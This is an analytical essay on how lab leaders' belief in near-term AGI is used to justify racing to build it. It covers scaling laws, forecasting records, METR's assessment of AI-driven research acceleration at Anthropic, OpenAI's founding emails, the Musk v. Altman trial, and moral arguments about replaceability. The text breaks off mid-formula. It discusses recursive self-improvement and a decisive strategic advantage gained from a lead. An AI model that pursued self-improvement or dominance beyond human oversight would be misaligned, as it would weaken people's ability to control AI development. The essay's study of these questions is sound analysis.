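# How belief in imminent AGI is used to justify racing to build it and to promise vast benefits

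## What lab insiders mean when they say AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Many leaders and employees of AI companies believe that it will arrive within a few years. From this they conclude that a careful company ought to be among the first to build AGI, an argument that dates back to OpenAI's founding emails. They also conclude that decades of scientific progress will then fit into a few years, and that the result could be a catastrophe or an extraordinary improvement in human life. In 2026 some of them began to use the same belief to argue for slowing down.

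Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time, do not share one definition of what they are building. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which tests economic usefulness more than intellect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for long periods. Superintelligence is a higher standard, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A system could meet one of these definitions and not another, so two people who predict different years may disagree only about what the word means.

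Two more terms recur in the debate. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster.

### Why they expect it soon

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and developers score it by its loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Around 2019 researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers put more computation into training. In its simplest form the curve is a power law:

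L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying C by ten always cuts L by the same percentage. Progress is expensive because each further step takes several times as much computation as the last, but it is predictable, so a company can plan around it.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained how it got from this curve to a forecast. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 it had still seemed possible that progress would stop because models lacked some ability, such as logical reasoning, long-term memory or handling images as well as text. Models had since overcome several of these obstacles. Training a model also cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room to spend more. Anthropic concluded that AI might equal or exceed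 human performance at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

The last step is the weak one, because a scaling law predicts loss but doesn't specify which abilities come with a given loss. People at the labs fill that gap from experience, since lower loss has so far brought broader ability. One measure of that growth in ability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI lists results of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the length doubled roughly every five months.

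The other half of the reasoning is the feedback loop. If AI can do AI research, progress no longer depends only on how many researchers a lab can hire. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automating the research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. Anthropic already saw the beginnings of this in 2023, in models that helped its researchers write code. People who accept the feedback loop expect progress to speed up in the last stretch before AGI, so they discount forecasts that merely extend the current trend.

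### Three claims that travel together

People who believe that AGI is near usually also believe that AI will then rapidly improve itself and set off an extreme acceleration of science and economic growth. These are three separate claims, though they are easy to hear as a single forecast. Understanding AI's reporter encountered all three at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley where many attendees were, in the local slang, "AGI-pilled". One session was a role-playing exercise run by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, describes AI soon reaching human level and the other two developments following.

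Lab insiders who say AGI is near are making a timing claim (AGI will come within a few years), an impact claim (it will transform the world when it comes) and an inevitability claim (someone will build it at about the same time, whatever any one lab does). Anthropic's 2023 document states the first two explicitly and only implies the third. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It wrote as if the speed of AI progress were outside its control, although it was about to become one of the main causes of that speed.

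The claims that AGI is near, that it is inevitable and that it will have a vast impact can each be true without the others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that even very capable AI will change the economy gradually, because firms, laws and habits have to adapt before an invention has much effect. Someone could agree with them and still expect AGI in 2028. Someone could also think that AGI is close and will transform everything, but that its arrival depends on the choices of a handful of companies, since very few can afford to train a frontier model. An argument for building AGI before others do needs the inevitability claim, and a promise of vast benefits needs the impact claim, so showing that AGI is near is not enough to support either.

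### How the stated dates have moved

In March 2023 Anthropic expected very large effects from AI "perhaps in the coming decade", but added that this view might be "completely wrongheaded" and biased by its own work. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more reserved, and in March 2025 put human-level AI five to ten years away.

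By the first half of 2026, the predicted dates had moved closer again. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is the likely result if the scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer", which would put it in 2027 or 2028. In the autumn, lab leaders gave near dates for more technical developments than AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that an avalanche of fundamental advances in how models learn from text was conceivable as soon as 2027. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that AI might imminently be speeding up its progress dramatically.

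Forecasts now put the predicted event one or two years away instead of ten, while the earliest year anyone named has moved later. Amodei's "as early as 2026" was a lower bound, not a central estimate, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. Still, in mid-2026 he was describing powerful AI as a year or two off.

### How the belief has fared as a forecast

The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, collects failed predictions of human-level AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent" machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially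 solved within a generation. Because the archive includes only failures, it can't establish how often such predictions fail, but it does show that eminent insiders have been confidently wrong by decades.

Today's labs have a measured trend, whereas Simon and Minsky were guessing. But Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010, also had a trend. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power, but more powerful hardware did not by itself produce intelligence. Scaling laws improve on Moravec's approach because they link computation to a measured property of the trained model, but the link from that property to "nearly all intellectual work" remains a matter of judgment.

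The recent record, however, suggests that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, scored 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were furthest off, that AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives the main figures. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

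| What people were forecasting | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, more bullish than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average of experts, superforecasters and the public | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
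| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

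Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to eighteen. That is a real bias, but a much smaller one than anybody else's. He estimates that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many readers had taken for an extreme scenario. He also explains his own mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he split the difference between it and the slower trend, but the faster one continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

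This evidence has limits. Todd already leaned toward short timelines when he wrote the review, and he helped choose what to score. Most rows concern either revenue or problems with checkable answers, which have always been the easiest problems to train AI on. Eighteen months is also a short period. But if the labs had simply been selling hype, the forecasts that missed should have been too high, or at least have missed in both directions, and almost all of them were too low.

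### Evidence that progress is speeding up

The feedback loop was for years the most speculative part of the insiders' reasoning. In November 2026 it acquired some measurements.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public part of METR's case for acceleration relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval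 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends partly on how the benchmarks are analyzed and which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and no other change of pace.

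Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, none of which it thought would clearly prevent further acceleration. Outsiders must therefore take the stronger part of the case on METR's word. METR has no obvious motive to exaggerate, and Mowshowitz observes that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible.

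A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

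Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that capability grows through more training computation and better methods, so if total growth doubles while computation grows as before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as they were. If computation supplied a third of the earlier growth, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplied half, 3 times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, then making discoveries two to three times as fast with no extra computation requires four to nine times as much labor. Because the easy discoveries are made first, the figure today would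 be higher, and Cotra settles on about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. If such gains compound, an extrapolation she calls naive reaches superintelligence within a year.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her figure of ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that newer models speed developers up, but METR no longer considers that kind of trial reliable. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the square root. If experiments matter much more than labor, the same doubling would need far more than ten times the labor, and a lab would run short of computation well before ideas.

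OpenAI's evidence is instead a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and a value of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

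How soon that might be depends on which period's trend one extends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures as also settling a long argument about whether pretraining had stopped yielding gains.

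The record covers only 13 models, and the sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve is an artifact of measurement, and adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into fragments. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. The flat part of the curve is the more interesting problem, because log-perplexity barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the later model was vastly more useful. Nearly all of that gain came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently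 because of reasoning models. Progress has therefore accelerated more than once, and AI doing AI research can explain at most the latest acceleration.

### What the record supports

These findings bear mainly on the timing claim. They are good evidence that AI is advancing faster than nearly everyone outside the labs expected, and fair evidence that the pace is still rising. Anyone who dismissed the insiders' dates in 2025 as salesmanship should now take them more seriously. The findings are weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in any given year, because the measurements concern well-specified tasks and AGI as defined above also covers work where nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

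The little evidence available on the impact claim favors people who expect slow effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that there have been none. People who predicted fast progress and slow effects have so far been right about both. This does not refute the impact claim, which is about what happens after AGI, but fast progress in models does not show how fast everything else will change.

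None of these forecasts is a test of the claim that AGI is inevitable. The closest thing to evidence is the labs' own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to be accelerating, which suggests that AGI does not depend on any single company. But Anthropic redacted METR's findings because they could speed up its competitors, a reason that makes sense only if one lab's actions can affect when the others reach AGI.

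## The argument that a careful lab must build it first

A company that cannot prevent AGI might still be able to influence who builds it. This thought lies behind the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and parts of it recur in later labs such as xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. Nobody can stop it, so somebody will build it.
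3. Whoever is at the front when it arrives will have outsized influence on how it goes.
4. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise be there.
5. Our joining adds little to the danger.
6. Therefore we should build it.

Only the opening line mentions a date, but the other lines depend heavily on it. The table shows how much stronger each claim is if AGI is near, and how much of it still holds if AGI is fifty years away.

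| Claim | What a near date adds | What remains at fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop it | Governments have no time to agree on a ban and enforce it | Somebody may build it eventually, but laws and treaties have decades to take shape |
| The front matters | Today's leading labs will probably still be leading | Very little, since today's leaders may no longer exist |
| We are more careful | The likely alternative has a name and a record, so a comparison is possible | Founders cannot vouch for whoever runs their company in fifty years |
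| Joining adds little danger | Rivals are nearly there, so one more lab can't bring AGI forward by much | A new lab has decades in which to speed up the field |
| So we should build it | Slower ways of helping would come too late | Research, training and lawmaking all have time to work |

The assumption that AGI is near supports the claim that nobody can stop it more than it supports any other part of the argument. "Nobody can stop it in the next two years" is much easier to defend than "nobody can ever stop it", but the weaker claim is enough only if AGI is in fact two years away.

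A near date for AGI both weakens and strengthens the case that a new lab adds to the danger. The lab can't bring the date forward much, but each month it takes away matters more. Suppose it brings AGI forward by six months. That removes a quarter of the remaining time for safety work if AGI was two years away, but one percent if it was fifty years away.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if building AGI is better than whatever else the same people could do with their talent and money, such as working for a regulator or doing safety research elsewhere.

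### The founding of OpenAI

Much of the argument appears in an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and other messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world, and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field.

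Altman's email gives no date for AGI. He went straight from "it will happen" to "someone else should do it first", and he would have drawn the same inference if AGI had been thirty years away. He also didn't consider whether a second contender would make the outcome more dangerous.

Over the following months, he explained why the new lab would be more careful than Google by pointing to its structure, not to a technical plan for making AI safe. A foundation would own the technology, and five people (he proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself) would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. By November he had added that the board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

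In February 2016, Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, "creating a deep mind" within two to three years might not pass 50% but would likely pass 10%. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied the same day that nobody could build human-level AI yet because several problems were unsolved and key ideas were missing. The two men disagreed about how near AGI was but kept working to the same plan. A 10% chance was enough for Musk because he thought a DeepMind victory would be so bad. Three years passed without AGI, but this didn't strictly prove either man wrong, because an argument that relies on a 10% chance is hard to refute by waiting.

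Belief in a close rival affected spending immediately. On the day OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. When co-founder Greg Brockman asked the following February whether to hold salaries steady, Musk answered that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay more.

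The founders had two aims that do not fit together well. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. A lab could achieve Brockman's aim by stopping anyone else from getting far ahead, without having to be first as Altman's aim requires.

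An outsider, whose name is redacted, warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very abruptly near the end of its development (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. OpenAI should therefore share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, while still sharing the benefits. Musk replied "Yup". Less than a month after the launch, OpenAI's plan for distributing AI widely already included a stage at which it would stop sharing its science.

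### What the founders said in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. By then the two sides were commercial rivals, so their testimony is weaker evidence of their motives than the emails, but it agrees with the emails about Google. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance". He also told the jury that he expected AI smarter than any human as soon as the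 following year.

Altman said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody would build AGI anyway. If Google's lead was so large that competing looked hopeless, the pace of the field in 2015 depended heavily on Google, and the founders were proposing to create a competitor that would give it a reason to speed up.

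The trial cast the most doubt on the premise that the new lab is the careful one. Altman testified that the founders did not think AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Click2Houston, 2026). He said that Musk had nevertheless wanted total control of a for-profit OpenAI at first, and that when the others asked what would happen to the company when he died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the race with Google. Musk's side drew on testimony from former OpenAI directors and executives that Altman was dishonest. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the testimony that no AI leader can easily claim to be more principled than the others.

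They also disagreed about money. Musk said that safety depends on AGI's builders being "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough capital. They may both be right, which would weaken the argument, because a lab might be unable to take the lead without the financial obligations that its founders set out to avoid. A founder's carefulness is relevant only if it lasts until AGI arrives. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, so the verdict did not settle who had stayed committed to the mission.

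People who all accepted that AGI was dangerous still disagreed about whether that justified racing to build it. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI in 2018, described the staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own, and Achiam told him that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition", Local News Matters reports. The American Bazaar (2026) adds that Achiam believed Musk was afraid another company would get to AGI first and misuse it. Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who went on to found a rival lab, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

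### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the risks of AI had made him question whether to work in the field at all. Part of his answer was that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, so people were wrong to think of it as fixed, like the odds in a throw of the dice. He reasoned that a company that trained its models carefully, published its safety methods and argued for sensible rules could leave the world at less risk than if the company did not exist.

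That is the right comparison to make, and Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the argument. He points out that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but they do not show what would have happened without the company. The evidence on that question comes from models and from the behavior of its rivals.

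Musk started xAI in July 2023 with the stated purpose of trying to "understand the true nature of the universe". *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) notes that he had been warning about AI for years before that. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) observes that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that each was trying to build a superintelligence to prevent that.

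Sutskever also left OpenAI, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In its founding statement, the company said it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. It planned to advance its models' capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. This removes the for-profit problem raised in the trial, at least on paper, but the company still aims to build superintelligence quickly.

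OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports Musk's claim that Anthropic's founders had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Musk and Altman distrust each other. Each new lab could in principle be more careful than all the earlier ones, but two rivals who each think the other is more reckless can't both be right. Founders judge their own carefulness by their intentions and everyone else's by their conduct, so nearly anyone considering starting a lab will believe theirs would be the careful one. Musk has since suggested giving leading labs a week or two to evaluate each other's models before release, which would at least leave the judgment to rivals with no reason to be lenient.

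In the same interview, with the editor of *The Economist* in July 2026, Musk said he had meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He said that founding it, and Anthropic's later split from it, had "accelerated AI", though he hadn't intended that. Everything seemed to lead to acceleration, so he could be sad about it or "join the club", according to the transcript by CEO Interviews. Musk treats this history as proof that nobody can stop AI, but it is better evidence against the premise that joining adds little to the danger, because by his own account two careful newcomers sped up the whole field.

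### Three different reasons for being at the front

People who defend building AGI to make it safe may have any of three plans in mind. The plans differ in how far ahead a lab has to be and in what it should do when safety work slows it down.

The most demanding plan is to build AGI first and so decide the outcome. Altman had this idea in June 2015, and Musk feared that DeepMind would do the same. The plan assumes that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. That is most plausible if AI starts to improve itself rapidly once AGI is close, because a lead of a few months could then become enormous and coming second would be worth almost nothing. A lab that believes this has to weigh every precaution that takes time against the risk of losing everything, including its chance to be careful.

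A more modest plan is to stay near the frontier because safety research needs the strongest models. This was Anthropic's main justification in 2023. The company argued that some of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. These methods include Constitutional AI, in which a model is trained with feedback from an AI that follows written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other. Anthropic also said that researchers need to know how their methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

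A lab with this plan doesn't need to win, and needs to sell only enough to pay for its research. Anthropic at first acted this way. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and didn't begin to deploy it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally kept its capabilities research unpublished so as not to speed up the field. The company admitted that the plan involves a "difficult trade-off," because safety research could hasten dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

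The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that by July 2026 even Musk conceded that Anthropic was "currently the leader in AI". The research plan doesn't give a lab a reason to lead, since a close second can study nearly the same problems. It is also unclear whether the researchers have to work for the company that builds the model. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic suggest that outsiders can do some of this work, although the lab has to let them in and, in METR's case, could limit what they published.

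Amodei calls his plan to lead the market so that rivals copy good practice a "race to the top". In November 2026 he wrote that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, not "rushing to build safe AI" before others can build the unsafe kind. For example, when recruits join his company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

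This mechanism should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and when a rival would be hurt more by losing people than by adopting the practice. Publishing a risk report meets these conditions, but delaying a model for months does not, because a rival that doesn't delay gains market share.

Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" in the plan. A leading company has more influence in getting others to improve, and a company further back still has some, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes. His admission bears on the premise that joining adds little to the danger. If influence and acceleration both grow with a lab's lead, the lab can't gain more influence without also speeding up the field.

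If AGI is near, the case for arriving first is stronger, because the race will end soon and today's leaders will probably win it. But the race to the top has less time to work, because rivals must notice a practice, lose employees over it and then adopt it, and two years allow only a few such rounds. If AGI were fifty years away, the race to the top would be by far the best of the three plans. Amodei still makes a version of the arrive-first argument about countries, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

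A lab can justify its work by the needs of research while running its business to stay ahead, so its actions are a better guide to its motives than its stated plan. A lab that is there for the research would accept a delay that lost it the lead but still left it with models strong enough to study.

### "Someone will build it anyway" as a moral argument

The prediction that AGI is inevitable justifies building it only if one also accepts a moral principle, roughly that an act can't be wrong because of its consequences if the same consequences would have followed without it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this principle in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), which opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it someone else will.

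Glover took seriously the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, because he thought consequences were what mattered. He also saw that it would permit even working as a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to do it. He rejected the usual reply, "what if everyone did that?", because the act, fully described, is taking such a job when an equally able person would otherwise take it. If everyone did that, nothing would change.

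Glover's own reply was to count the side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful work, which his replacement probably wouldn't have done. Refusing on principle may also shift opinion among colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he must constantly deceive people, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover particularly stressed what he called spirals, in which each person's choice affects how others choose. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. He accepted that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offer might still be right to take the job.

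Each new AI lab makes it more likely that somebody will build AGI, which gives the next founder a better reason to start one. The claim that somebody will build it anyway can be doubtful when the first founder makes it and become true because enough people act on it.

A more basic difference between the two cases is that the weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so the number of scientists is the same whoever fills it. OpenAI and Anthropic each added a lab to those already running. "Someone else will do it" may therefore show that AGI would have come anyway, but the newcomer may still have changed when it comes and how many labs are competing to build it.

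A founder might answer that one lab's effect on the date is too small to matter. Glover answered this kind of argument too, by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each take one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, however small. If ten labs contributed equally to bringing AGI forward by five years, each would be responsible for six months.

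Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, a lab can't excuse itself by saying that the others would have gone ahead anyway, because each of the others could say the same.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the best defense of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. William MacAskill argues that people should measure the good or harm they do against what their replacement would have done. If a doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, taking the job saves one. An altruistic engineer may likewise work for an oil company if someone else would otherwise do the job and emit at least as much, and if she gives her earnings away. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran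 factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews.

Schindler also ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Similarly, George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, is told that if he turns down a job making chemical weapons, it will go to someone who would pursue it with far greater zeal. In both cases the reluctant person does good partly by doing the job badly. A frontier lab can't do that, because it has to build powerful AI about as fast as its less careful rivals or lose the position that was supposed to justify building it. It can instead offer a better-made product, so the strength of this defense depends on how much more careful the lab is than its rivals.

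MacAskill also warns that people who enter a field for altruistic reasons may pick up their colleagues' values. His remedies include legally binding commitments and public declarations that would be embarrassing to go back on. The labs have made similar promises about when they would stop, and how well they have kept them is part of the evidence on whether joining a lab makes AI safer.

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway fits ordinary employees better than it fits founders or the most gifted researchers. If an ordinary engineer turns down a job at a frontier lab, someone else will fill the vacancy. But Altman's plan in 2015 depended on hiring many of the field's top 50 people, and Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that large computing clusters matter less. If they were right, those researchers were hard to replace, and their refusal would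 have made a difference.

Some people would object to judging the decision only by its outcomes. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Williams defended something similar with the case of a traveler who can save nineteen captives from a firing squad by shooting the twentieth himself. He thought the traveler probably should shoot, but that a morality which counts only outcomes makes the decision look too easy and ignores the person's integrity. Glover admired people who live by Solzhenitsyn's principle, but he thought that following it regardless of the outcome meant putting one's own clean hands ahead of other people's lives.

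AI founders are on Glover's side of that dispute because they justify their work by its results. They therefore have to show that adding another lab makes the world better off, and can't rely on good intentions or on the fact that others were already building.

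## Whether another careful lab makes the outcome safer

A little arithmetic separates what a careful newcomer adds from what it costs. Suppose that the existing labs would cause a catastrophe with probability r0 if one of them built AGI first, and that the newcomer would cause one with probability r1. The newcomer gets there first with probability p. Its entry makes everyone hurry, which adds d to the risk whoever wins. Its example also leads rivals to adopt better practices, which lowers their risk by k. Without the newcomer the risk is r0, and with it the risk is

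p(r1 + d) + (1 − p)(r0 − k + d)

Entry therefore helps only if

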